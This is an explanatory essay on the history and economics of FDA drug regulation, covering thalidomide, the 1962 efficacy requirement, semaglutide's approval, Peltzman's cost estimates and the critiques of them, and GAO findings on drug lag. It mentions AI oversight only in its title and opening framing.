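# The FDA's record in regulating drugs, and what it implies for AI oversight

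## How did the FDA gain control over drugs, and how does approval work?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US agency that decides which medicines firms may sell in the United States. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services and also oversees most food, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco. It regulates drugs through approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and the agency uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. Economists, doctors and patients have argued for half a century over whether the FDA uses this power well. The argument now also matters to AI policy, because some proposals for overseeing advanced AI models are based on the drug system.

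The FDA gained its power over drugs in three steps, in 1906, 1938 and 1962. Each step changed what happened to a drug by default, when the government had proved nothing or had not yet reached a decision.

### From seizing bad drugs to approving good ones

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs from interstate trade. The Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, which became the FDA in 1930, enforced it. Firms did not have to show the government anything before they started selling a drug, and the burden of proof was on the government (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). In 1910 the bureau seized a worthless product called Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, but the Supreme Court ruled against the government because the act did not cover false claims that a medicine worked. Congress responded in 1912 by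 banning false therapeutic claims, but only where the seller intended to defraud, which is hard to prove. When a former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh promoted an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes, the government showed the court the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found for him.

A bill to overhaul the law reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The elixir killed 107 people, many of them children. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which for the first time required firms to show that a drug was safe before they marketed it. A firm applied to the FDA and could start selling if the agency did not object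 within 60 days.

In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, already on sale in Western Europe, as a sedative in the United States under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA that year. She found the safety evidence more anecdotal than clinical. The law let her hold the drug for only 60 days at a time, so for over a year she asked for more data whenever the period was about to run out. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. When a letter in a British medical journal connected thalidomide with nerve damage, she also asked for evidence that it would not harm a fetus. Thousands of children were born with shortened or missing limbs, and in November 1961 doctors in Europe linked these defects to the drug. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

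Merrell had sent thalidomide to 1,200 American physicians without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, an anniversary history from 2012, links the drug to 17 deformed infants in the United States. Firms routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to try them on patients, according to a companion FDA history, and no rule required a firm to tell the agency that it was testing a drug on people.

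Kelsey held thalidomide back under the 1938 safety law, when there was no efficacy rule for her to apply. Her success is therefore good evidence for safety review before sale, at least when the reviewer is stubborn. It is much weaker evidence for requiring firms to prove that their drugs work, a rule that later gained prestige from the episode.

That rule had a separate origin. Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He believed patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising was misleading them. His bill made little progress until the thalidomide story broke in the American press in July 1962. He then reintroduced it with provisions the FDA had drafted, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962.

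In *Reputation and Power*, his history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that officials used the crises of 1937 and 1962 to win powers they already wanted. The usual account is that disasters pushed a passive agency into action, but Melnick (2011), in *Power to the People or to the Professionals*, finds Carpenter's account convincing. According to Carpenter, officials were informally weighing efficacy well before 1962 because they reasoned that nobody can judge a drug's safety apart from its intended use. If he is right, the 1962 law partly ratified existing practice, which makes it harder to measure the law's effects by comparing the years before and after it.

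### What changed in 1962

The best-known change is the efficacy requirement, under which a firm must show that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it. The statute requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Congress gave little guidance on what those words meant, and according to Carpenter, the FDA's own scientists equated them with randomised, double-blind trials. In these trials, chance decides who receives the drug and who receives a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors know which is which. The amendments also required the agency to review the drugs it had cleared for safety alone since 1938, to check whether they worked.

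Firms now also needed the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, and participants had to give informed consent. Other provisions covered factory standards, side-effect reporting and prescription drug advertising.

Finally, the amendments ended automatic approval. The FDA had 180 days to decide, but a drug no longer went on sale if the time ran out, so the deadline lost most of its force. *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, followed the applications that firms submitted in 1975. By May 1979 the FDA had approved 69 of them, after an average of about 20 months, and had met the six-month limit for only one. Inaction by an overworked reviewer, which would have let a drug through in 1961, kept it off the market after 1962. Economists still dispute how this affected the supply of new drugs.

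### One drug from the laboratory to the pharmacy

Semaglutide, which the Danish firm Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic, took a fairly ordinary route to approval. The FDA first approved it in 2017 for type 2 diabetes, though it is now famous for weight loss. William Chong's *Cross-Discipline Team Leader Review*, a summary written for the agency, records what reviewers knew at each point.

The firm first tested semaglutide in animals. It gave the drug to mice for up to three months, rats for up to six and monkeys for up to twelve, looking for toxic effects, and ran two-year cancer studies in mice and rats. Both species developed more tumours of the thyroid's C-cells, the rats at exposures no higher than a patient would receive. Such a finding does not stop a drug, but researchers look for the same risk in the human trials, and if those cannot settle the question, doctors receive a warning.

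Before testing a drug in humans, a firm files an investigational new drug application with its animal data, its trial plan and the approval of an ethics board. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, the FDA then has 30 days to object, and the trials may begin if it does not. A firm can no longer sell a drug just because the FDA has not objected, and needs the agency's explicit approval.

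Trials then run in three phases. The typical figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, mostly healthy volunteers | Several months | Find tolerable doses and acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and refine the questions for phase 3 | About 33% |
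| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Test whether the drug benefits patients; find rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these shares leave six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials.

Semaglutide's phase 3 programme was larger than most, with more than 8,000 adults, according to Novo Nordisk. After 30 weeks, patients on the drug had lowered their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points more than patients on placebo. HbA1c is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, in this case avoiding blindness, kidney failure and heart disease. A separate two-year trial, designed to check for heart attacks and strokes, found no excess risk of either. It also found more complications of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, mainly among patients who already had it. Nobody had expected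 this, because better control of blood sugar ought to reduce such complications.

On 5 December 2016 Novo Nordisk submitted its new drug application, the file of trial, manufacturing and labelling data with which a firm asks for approval. About two dozen FDA specialists worked on it, covering statistics, toxicology, manufacturing and the injector pens. They found that users confused two pen models because both could deliver the same dose, and the firm changed one of them. The FDA had committed itself to act by 5 December 2017. Its standard goal is ten months, but for a wholly new drug that clock starts only after a 60-day check that the file is complete.

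The retinopathy finding was one reason the FDA sent the application to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that votes on the agency's questions. The FDA invited written comments in its *Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2017) before the panel's public meeting on 18 October 2017. Members voted 16 to 0 for approval, with one abstention, according to Novo Nordisk's *Semaglutide receives positive 16-0 vote in favour of approval* (2017). The FDA does not have to follow such votes, but it usually does.

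Chong recommended approval but conceded that the eye problem remained unexplained. In an earlier diabetes trial, intensive control of blood sugar had worsened retinopathy at first, and the effect had reversed after about three years, but no one had taken semaglutide in a trial for more than two years. He reasoned that doctors can monitor and treat retinopathy, and that a warning on the label would be enough. Novo Nordisk (2017) announced that the FDA had approved the drug on the goal date. If the FDA had refused, it would have sent a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies, and the firm could have fixed them and tried again.

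The FDA continues to monitor drugs after they go on sale, because a trial of a few thousand people can easily miss a harm that affects one patient in ten thousand. Firms must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning of them, and doctors and patients may also send reports. The FDA received 1.2 million new reports in 2016. These reports are hard to interpret because a reaction may be a coincidence, many reactions go unreported, and the agency often does not know how many people took the drug. The agency therefore built Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and health records for signs of harm, though researchers disagree about how useful it has been.

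Since 2007, the FDA has also been able to require a firm to run a postmarketing study, which takes place after approval, to assess a known serious risk, follow up a signal of one, or look for one that the data suggest (Chong, 2018, *Introductory Remarks*). Its approval letter for semaglutide required a study in patients aged 10 to 17, due to be completed in December 2026, nine years after the FDA approved the drug for adults. A firm must file a separate application to market a drug for a new use, as Novo Nordisk did in March 2019 for the use of Ozempic to reduce heart attacks and strokes (FDA, *Supplement Approval*). Within the agency, monitoring drugs after approval has long had less prestige than approving them. According to Melnick, the FDA's leading scientists had staked their reputations on judging trials and were reluctant to admit mistakes about drugs they had approved.

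### Years of trials, months of review

For drugs approved between 2015 and 2022, the FDA's review took roughly one year, after several years of development. Complaints that the agency takes a decade to approve a drug usually count both periods. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) measured them separately for 340 of these drugs. For drugs outside the FDA's programmes for speeding up development, the median time from the request to start human trials was 7.2 years to the application for approval and 8.3 years to approval. For drugs in at least one such programme, the medians were 6.0 and 7.0 years.

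Other estimates give different totals but similar proportions. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* puts the total at about 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020, including 1.3 years for the regulatory process. Laboratory and animal work beforehand takes another 2 to 6.5 years, according to the MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*.

Shortening the review and shortening the trials require different remedies. More reviewers and firmer deadlines can speed up the review, but halving a one-year review saves only six months out of eight years. The length of the trials depends on how much evidence the FDA demands, how quickly the disease progresses, how fast the firm can recruit patients and how urgently it runs the trials. Some of those trials would happen under any regulatory system, since firms need to know whether their drugs work and doctors want proof. The FDA is therefore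 responsible for more than the year of review but less than the full eight years, and its share can't be calculated by simple subtraction.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator that decides on incomplete evidence can make two kinds of mistakes. Wrongful approval means letting a harmful or useless product onto the market, as happened with thalidomide in Europe. Wrongful delay means keeping a useful product off the market, temporarily or permanently. GAO found that propranolol, an important advance in treating high blood pressure, reached patients in the United Kingdom more than seven years before it reached Americans. Kelsey's requests for more data in 1961 would have counted as wrongful delay if thalidomide had been harmless, and she could not know at the time that it was harmful.

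Requiring more proof generally makes the FDA less likely to approve a bad drug but more likely to reject or delay a good one. For decades the FDA read "substantial evidence" as at least two convincing trials, though it often accepted less. Under the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has about one chance in 40 of appearing to work in a single trial, and about one in 1,600 in two independent trials. The second trial is thus a strong guard against wrongful approval. It also requires more money and patients, and sometimes takes years, and if the drug is good, the delay harms people who needed it.

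The Congressional Research Service describes the history of drug law as a tension between making drugs available and making sure they are safe and effective. Most later reforms have favoured quicker or cheaper access, with some tightening in 2007 and 2022:

- **1983:** The Orphan Drug Act gave tax credits and seven years of market exclusivity to firms that develop drugs for rare diseases.
- **1984:** The Hatch-Waxman Act let makers of generic copies rely on the original drug's trials, and strengthened patent protection for the originals.
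- **1992:** Congress introduced user fees, payments by drug firms that fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency formalised accelerated approval, which rests on surrogate endpoints.
- **1997:** The FDA Modernization Act let the agency accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, and rewarded firms for testing drugs in children.
- **2007:** The FDA Amendments Act let the agency require postmarketing studies of serious risks and restrict how firms distribute dangerous drugs.
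- **2012:** The FDA Safety and Innovation Act created the "breakthrough therapy" track for promising drugs against serious diseases.
- **2016:** The 21st Century Cures Act pushed the FDA to consider evidence from outside randomised trials when firms seek new uses for approved drugs.
- **2022:** The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act let the FDA insist that a confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

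## Did the 1962 efficacy requirement do more harm than good?

Far fewer new drugs reached the American market after Congress passed the 1962 amendments. Firms introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single active chemical that nobody had marketed before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new products, most of them combinations of existing ingredients, fell from 298 a year to 94. These counts do not show whether patients gained or lost, because a law against useless drugs is supposed to reduce the number of new drugs, and the reduction harms patients only if useful drugs disappear too.

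In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that many good drugs had disappeared. He put the net loss to consumers as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases. According to the political scientist David Seidman in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), Milton Friedman publicised the findings in a *Newsweek* column, and a Senate subcommittee held five days of hearings that its staff saw as a chance to refute them.

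### Predicting the drugs that never arrived

Peltzman first had to estimate how many drugs firms would have introduced without the law. He assumed that firms want a certain number of different drugs on the market, that this number grows with the market, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number already there:

new drugs this year = *k* × (drugs wanted − drugs already on the market)

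Here *k* is the fraction of the gap that firms close in a year. Nobody can observe the number of drugs wanted, so Peltzman replaced it with two measures of the size of the market. He then estimated the equation on 15 yearly observations, from 1948 to 1962:

new drugs this year = −2,990 + 471.4*X* + 45.6*P* − 0.672*N*

| Term | What it measures | Standard error | What the estimate implies |
|---|---|---|---|
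| *X* | Logarithm of prescriptions sold outside hospitals, in millions | 75.6 | 1% more prescriptions goes with about 4.7 more new drugs a year |
| *P* | Logarithm of consumer spending on doctors' services, adjusted for inflation | 32.1 | 1% more spending goes with about 0.5 more new drugs a year |
| *N* | New chemical entities introduced since 1945, up to the previous year | 0.113 | Each extra drug already on the market means about 0.67 fewer new ones |

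*X* and *P* are three-year averages centred two years earlier, because a drug took about two years to develop at the time. The coefficient on *N* means that firms close roughly two-thirds of the gap each year. The estimate for doctors' services is 1.4 times its standard error, so its true value could easily be zero, and the equation's predictions depend mostly on prescriptions.

Peltzman forecast the years after 1962 using the actual figures for prescriptions and doctors' services. For *N* he added up the drugs the equation predicted, because the real total already reflected the law. The forecast averaged 41 new drugs a year, almost the same as before 1962, but the actual average was about 16. He attributed the whole gap of 25 to the amendments.

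Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which seems to weaken this conclusion. Peltzman answered that the variables in his equation account for nearly all of that slump. In his model, a burst of new drugs fills the gap in the market, and introductions drop until the market has grown enough to reopen it. On this view the slump was temporary, and introductions would have recovered to more than 40 a year without the law.

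The answer is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Peltzman fitted four coefficients to 15 observations that included the slump, so it is not surprising that the equation reproduces it. The predicted recovery matters more, but nobody could observe whether it would have happened because the law changed first.

He did offer two checks. He first estimated a similar relationship across 42 drug categories in 1960–62 and used it to project that introductions in 1963–70 would average 106% of their 1960–62 level. The actual figure was 43%. However, the relationship explained only 14% of the differences between categories. He also compared the United States with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

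### From missing drugs to a tax

Peltzman then measured the loss in consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. If a patient would pay up to $10 for a medicine that costs $6, the surplus is $4. The total for all buyers is the area between the demand curve and the price, which is a triangle when the curve is a straight line.

Before the law, new drugs cost on average about 1.2 times as much as older drugs in the same category. On Peltzman's demand curve, sales would have dropped to zero at about 1.87 times the older drugs' price. The new drugs held about 12.6% of a market worth roughly $1.2 billion a year, so he valued their benefit to consumers at half of (1.87 − 1.20) × 12.6% × $1.2 billion, or about $52 million a year. After the law, demand was lower and the same calculation gives about $10 million, a loss of about $42 million a year for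 each year's new drugs. Because drugs stay in use for a long time, Peltzman counted this loss in every later year, discounted at 10%, for a total of $420 million for each year the law was in force.

The calculation so far treats all the lost demand as a real loss. Kefauver's supporters would have said that demand fell because firms could no longer exaggerate, which would be a gain. Peltzman tested this by comparing each drug's sales one year and four years after its introduction. If advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they should have found out by using the drugs, and sales should have dropped. New chemical entities from 1960–62 had 8.3% of the prescriptions in their categories after both one year and four, while their price relative to older drugs fell from 1.41 to 1.33. From this small decline in demand, he estimated that consumers had wasted only $0.4 million on ineffective new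 drugs in the first year after introduction.

With this correction, the net loss was about $400 million a year if drugs stay useful forever, or $330 million if they last 15 years. He added $50 million for weaker price competition. He arrived at his tax of 5–10% by comparing the total loss with the roughly $5 billion a year Americans spent on drugs.

The dollar figures are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. The size of the triangle depends on how strongly buyers react to price. Peltzman estimated this in two ways, with results that differed by a factor of ten, and used values halfway between them. He also warned readers not to take his estimates too literally and to treat them as orders of magnitude.

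Since sales may be a poor guide to medical value, he also looked at expert opinion. California's public-assistance programme listed 43% of the new chemical entities from 1946–62 as eligible for payment, but only 29% of those from 1964–70. In Illinois the shares were 31% and 27%. Neither state's experts seemed to think more highly of the drugs that had met the efficacy requirement. Hospitals, which often buy through specialist committees, at first bought far less of the pre-1962 drugs than ordinary pharmacies did, but they had largely caught up after four years.

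Evidence from the American Medical Association's drug handbook was more favorable to the law. Peltzman searched the handbook for any suggestion that a drug did not work, was unproven, or was no better than a cheaper one. He found 16 such drugs among 80 from 1960–62 and nine among 94 from 1964–70, so the share of doubtful drugs fell from 20% to 10%. The number in the worst group, those with no established effect, fell from eight to two. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Peltzman gave it little weight because the money wasted on doubtful drugs came to about a third of consumer surplus in both periods. But halving the share of doubtful drugs is what an efficacy rule is meant to do, so his claim that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect seems too strong.

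### How much of the fall did the law cause?

The economists Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins disputed the paper in a 1975 comment in the same journal, and Peltzman replied. Much of the wider debate was about whether he had blamed the law for a decline that had other causes.

The FDA at first denied that anything important had been lost. At the 1973 Senate hearings, its officials said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Seidman reports that Peltzman later pointed out a statistically significant shift in an unpublished version of the FDA's own list. Sales data do not support the FDA's case either. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas counted 233 new chemical entities in 1957–61 and 76 in 1967–71. These products' share of drug sales fell proportionally slightly more, from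 20% to 5.5%. If the law had mainly removed weak products, the average new drug's market share should have risen, but it did not. Sales understate the value of drugs for rare diseases, though Grabowski and his colleagues saw no reason to think that this bias had grown.

By 1974 the FDA had a different explanation for the fall in new drug introductions. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, argued that the industry had matured. Firms had already found antibiotics, diuretics, tranquillisers and drugs for high blood pressure, and the remaining diseases were the ones scientists understood least. He noted that introductions were also falling in England, France and Germany. Others thought that thalidomide had made doctors and firms more cautious regardless of the law. The economist Stanley Lebergott said that venturesome research would have declined even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".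 Safety testing had also become more sophisticated and more expensive, and firms had their own reasons to do more of it.

Peltzman's equation cannot rule out any of these explanations because it includes measures of demand and a count of existing drugs, but no measure of the difficulty or cost of research. If research became harder after 1962 for any reason, the equation would still predict about 41 drugs a year, and the shortfall would look like an effect of the law.

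An earlier study by the economist Martin Baily tried to separate the effects of regulation from those of exhausted research opportunities, using the number of recent discoveries as a sign of exhaustion. Both seemed to matter in data up to 1969. When Grabowski and colleagues extended the data to 1974, the effect of exhaustion almost vanished. The number of recent discoveries may be a bad measure of research opportunities, however, so this result does not show that they remained plentiful.

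The researchers compared the United States with Britain to better isolate the requirement's effect. Fewer remaining research opportunities, fear of another thalidomide disaster and better toxicology should have affected British firms about as much as American ones. Britain introduced safety reviews before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. For each country, the researchers counted the new chemical entities that its industry discovered and introduced at home, then divided that number by the industry's research spending about five years earlier.

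| Period | United States: new drugs per $1 million of research | Britain: new drugs per $1 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research output per dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Because research became less productive in both countries, Peltzman was wrong to blame the American law for the entire decline. But the decline was about twice as large in the United States. In the 1970s, after Britain had adopted its own efficacy rule, productivity fell faster there than in the United States.

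The researchers assumed that without the 1962 law, American productivity would have fallen after 1960 at the British rate, about 15% a year. They estimated that the further drop once the law was in force made each new drug cost 2.3 times as much to develop. Other versions of the model, which allowed for longer development times or used the FDA's review times as a measure of strictness, gave factors as low as 1.8. On these estimates, regulation caused more than a third of the total rise in the cost of a new drug.

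The method probably understates the law's effect in some ways. British firms also wanted to sell in the United States, so American rules raised their costs too, and Britain's own safety reviews may have slowed them. The calculation treats both effects as unrelated to regulation. A less noticed error overstates the law's effect. The model treats the law as being in force for all of 1962, but Kennedy signed it in October, when introductions had already slumped. The British data also cover only two years before the change.

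Other evidence supports the finding that the law raised costs. Peltzman extrapolated the rise in research spending before 1960 and also concluded that the amendments had roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. Paperwork grew too. Parke-Davis needed 27 pages to market a drug in 1938, 430 pages in 1958 and 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962. Its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine ran to about 72,000 pages, according to Seidman. American firms also increasingly launched their drugs in Britain first, which a worldwide shortage of ideas cannot explain. Grabowski and Vernon reported in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) that two-thirds of the American discoveries that reached Britain in 1960–62 had gone on sale in the United States first. By 1972–74 the share was 29%.

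According to Carpenter, the FDA was already weighing efficacy informally before 1962. Commissioner George Larrick confirmed this to Congress in 1964, saying that if the agency had used the dictionary definition of safety, it would have had to remove insulin from the market. It therefore considered whether lifesaving drugs worked. But it could not require firms to submit evidence of effectiveness, and Seidman describes much of the evidence it did receive as little better than testimonials. The 1962 law turned this limited, informal practice into a general rule with demanding standards of proof. So a comparison of the years before and after 1962 measures the effect of that change, which is smaller than the effect of having efficacy review at all.

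The law, then, probably caused a large part of the decline in new drugs, but not all of it. If it caused half, the loss to consumers would be about half what Peltzman estimated. The savings on useless drugs would also be about half as large, since he regarded them as a by-product of having fewer drugs of every kind. The law would still have caused a net loss, though a smaller one. That conclusion depends on the assumption that doctors soon find out which drugs work.

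### Could doctors tell which drugs worked?

Peltzman assumed that four years of experience were enough to reveal a drug's true value. He admitted that he chose four years partly because a longer period would have left too few post-1962 drugs to study. At the hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson asked him whether market demand determined a product's scientific value. Peltzman said no, but argued that if a drug has real merit, somebody ought to be buying it. Nelson replied with the example of a drug that doctors prescribed often even though most experts thought they should hardly ever use it.

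Seidman explains why doctors may be slow to learn whether a drug works. They choose the drug but neither pay for it nor take it. Without a large controlled experiment, they usually learn little from their own patients. Many patients recover without treatment, and others improve because they expect to, so a useless drug can appear to succeed again and again. Doctors in the 1960s also got much of their information from the firms selling the drugs.

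Peltzman's own figures suggest that buyers learned slowly. Among the 16 pre-1962 drugs that the medical association's handbook had cast doubt on, market share fell by an average of 12.9% a year between the first and fourth years. He took this as a sign that buyers were discovering the truth, and to some extent they were. But at that rate a drug still has about two-thirds of its original share in the fourth year, when learning is supposed to be complete, and takes five years to lose half. Stable average sales over four years are therefore weak evidence that the drugs were worth what people paid.

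The Drug Efficacy Study, the review of older drugs that the 1962 amendments required, provided a more direct test. Between 1966 and 1969, National Research Council panels examined the evidence for more than 3,000 products and 16,000 claims about what they could treat. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051, nearly a third, not effective, with 167 still undecided. The ineffective products had been on sale since before the law, so when the panels began work, doctors had had about as long to judge them as Peltzman's method allows, and in many cases much longer.

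These results seem to conflict with Peltzman's finding that waste was trivial, partly because he studied different products. His main estimates cover only new chemical entities, whereas the Drug Efficacy Study also covered combinations and copies, which were far more numerous. Peltzman noted that the medical association's handbook was highly critical of combination drugs, usually because only one ingredient helped with a given symptom. He tried to estimate demand for combinations and copies but got contradictory results, so he assumed they gave consumers no net benefit and left them out of most of his calculations.

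He considered this omission conservative because it left out any loss from the disappearance of combinations and other non-novel products, but it also left out any gain. These products had total annual sales comparable to those of new chemical entities, and their numbers fell by two-thirds after 1962. If many were as poor as the Drug Efficacy Study suggests, his estimate misses a large part of the law's benefit. He acknowledged this possibility but did not quantify it.

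But the 1,051 failures do not prove that the law did more good than harm. Under the "substantial evidence" standard, a product could fail just because nobody had tested it properly. The count also treats a product that hardly anyone bought the same as a bestseller. To convert it into money or health, we would need to know how much people spent on each product and what they would have taken instead. The count does show that many unproven products had stayed on the market, and that someone had to examine the evidence to identify them.

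A useless drug can do patients much more harm than wasting their money. Someone with a serious infection who takes a medicine that does nothing loses the chance to take one that works. Peltzman's estimate of waste mostly measures money spent on drugs that did not deliver what buyers expected. It leaves out extra illness, and he did not address safety in the paper. In separate work he tentatively concluded that the amendments had neither brought significant safety benefits nor held back any extraordinary advance.

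### What required trials teach

The efficacy requirement keeps some products off the market, but it also produces knowledge. Trial results are useful to doctors, insurers, rival firms and future researchers, but the firm that pays for a trial receives only part of this value. It also has little reason to run a rigorous trial of a product that is already selling well, since a bad result would hurt sales. After 1962 a firm could not sell a drug without convincing trial evidence that it worked, which gave the firm a strong reason to run the trials.

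In January 2017 the FDA described 22 products that had looked promising in phase 2 trials but failed in larger phase 3 trials. Fourteen did not show the expected benefit, one was unsafe, and seven had both problems. One of the 22 was torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, and so seemed likely to prevent heart attacks. A doctor watching patients' cholesterol readings would have concluded that it was working very well. But in a trial of about 15,000 patients, those who took it had more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, and were more likely to die, than those who did not.

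The FDA chose these cases to make a point, so they do not show how often phase 3 trials overturn promising phase 2 results. Such reversals are probably common, since most drugs that enter phase 3 go no further, although firms sometimes stop for commercial reasons. The cases also leave out the opposite error, in which a firm abandons a good drug after an unlucky early trial. It is also unclear how many of the 22 trials firms would have run without a legal requirement. Firms would surely have run some, because insurers and doctors now expect good evidence, but those expectations developed under a system that had required such evidence for decades.

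Peltzman recognised that reliable testing might help the industry as well as patients. Buyers who cannot tell good drugs from bad will be wary of all new drugs, so a trusted certificate could make them more willing to buy, and the law might even have increased innovation. He found no sign of this. In categories that received new chemical entities, the new drugs' share of sales a year after introduction fell from 10.7% in 1960–62 to 6.4% in 1964–69, at roughly the same relative price. This is good evidence that certification did not create a boom in demand in the 1960s. It is not much evidence of the wider value of trials, because sales of new drugs do not measure what doctors gain when they learn to stop using an old drug, or to avoid one that never reaches the market.

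The cost of trials is also a bigger problem for drugs with fewer patients. A firm can spread the expense of a large trial over millions of people with high blood pressure, but perhaps not over a few thousand with a rare disease. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on rare-disease drugs, traces the idea of "orphaned" drugs to the years after 1962, when the law had made clinical trials more rigorous and more costly. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 was partly meant to correct this side effect.

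No study has compared the value of the knowledge gained from required trials with the value of the drugs that were never developed because of the trials' cost. Nor has any study isolated the effect of the efficacy requirement. The 1962 amendments also gave the FDA control over human trials and ended automatic approval, and the estimates by Peltzman and by Grabowski and his colleagues cover all these changes together. Casey Mulligan's much later estimates, which revive Peltzman's general approach, fill neither gap. If most of the cost came from the other changes, repealing the efficacy requirement alone might recover much less than Peltzman's $300–400 million a year. An economist on a government review panel in the 1970s concluded that the available evidence did not allow firm judgments about the law's overall effect on consumers, and that is still a fair assessment. There is good evidence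 that the law made drugs much more expensive to develop, but the evidence that it left patients worse off depends on doctors' early impressions of drugs, which the Drug Efficacy Study gives strong reason not to trust.

The missing drugs are also hard to argue about because most of them never existed. At the hearings, Senator Nelson repeatedly demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug available in Britain but not in the United States, and told him that his case failed without one. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs but would not base his argument on a list. He said he was an economist and that his argument depended as much on drugs firms had never developed as on drugs Americans could not yet buy. Drugs that reached other countries first are easier to study because they have names and launch dates.

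## How long were drugs delayed, and what did the delays cost?

Critics of the FDA use the term "drug lag" for the time between a drug's availability in another country and in the United States. By the late 1970s, they could document it with records of how long the agency took to review applications and lists of drugs that British patients had received before Americans did.

### Twenty months or thirty-four?

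In June 1979 the General Accounting Office told a House subcommittee that the 80 applications the FDA approved in fiscal year 1978 had taken an average of 34 months, while those submitted in 1975 had taken about 20 months (Ahart 1979, *The Food and Drug Administration's Drug Approval Process*). Both figures were far above the legal limit of six months.

The averages differ because they count different applications. The FDA's figure of 34 months is the average for everything it approved in one year, and it is inflated by applications that had been stuck for years. GAO tracked the 132 applications submitted in 1975, but its average covers only the 69 that had been approved by May 1979. That average is too low, because any application approved later would have raised it.

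The 34-month figure also combines drugs with different approval times. In GAO's full 1980 report, drugs approved in 1978 took 20 months if the FDA considered them important, meaning at least a modest improvement on existing treatments, and 36 months otherwise. But 1978 was an unusual year. In the 1975 group, important drugs took slightly longer than the others, even though the FDA had set up a priority review for them that year.

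The FDA accounted for about 17 of the 20 months, and much of that time had little to do with judging whether drugs worked. In 25 applications that GAO examined, the review of chemistry and manufacturing took 17 months, about nine months longer than the medical and animal reviews. Inspectors had to visit factories, and laboratories had to check the firm's test methods. Typing and processing the chemists' evaluations and letters sometimes took more than four months. Medical officers spent only about a quarter of their time on applications to market drugs, and half of the officers handled 84% of the new applications. In 17 of 45 cases the reviewer changed partway through, and firms said the replacement would start again on the data. Nearly half the reviewers GAO interviewed waited until their colleagues had finished their own reviews before telling a firm about problems.

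The industry was responsible for more of the delay than the three months attributed to it. The FDA sent back 129 of the 132 applications for more information, some of them four times. Firms blamed vague guidelines, and one official described "the target moving faster than the bullet". But when GAO asked about 27 applications that were still unapproved after about 40 months, the firms generally agreed with the FDA's criticisms. They planned to fix only 15 of the 27, and had given ten of those a low priority, often because the market was small. One firm admitted that its production staff had ignored new manufacturing rules because the "old hands" did not think the agency would insist. The FDA complained that some companies used its reviewers as sounding boards for drugs they were not committed to selling. The 20-month average leaves all of this out because it covers only successful applications.

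GAO also compared approval times for 14 important drugs in six countries, all of which required proof that drugs were safe and effective. Approval took an average of 5 months in Britain, 12 in Switzerland, 16 in Canada, 17 in Norway, 23 in the United States and 28 in Sweden. The health department, the FDA's parent, objected that the sample favoured drugs that other countries had approved first. That objection is fair for comparisons of launch dates, which also depend on when a firm applies, but it does not explain the longer FDA reviews of drugs whose makers applied in the United States and Britain at almost the same time. Prazosin, for high blood pressure, took 40 months in the United States and six in Britain. Cimetidine, for ulcers, took 13 months in the United States and two in Britain.

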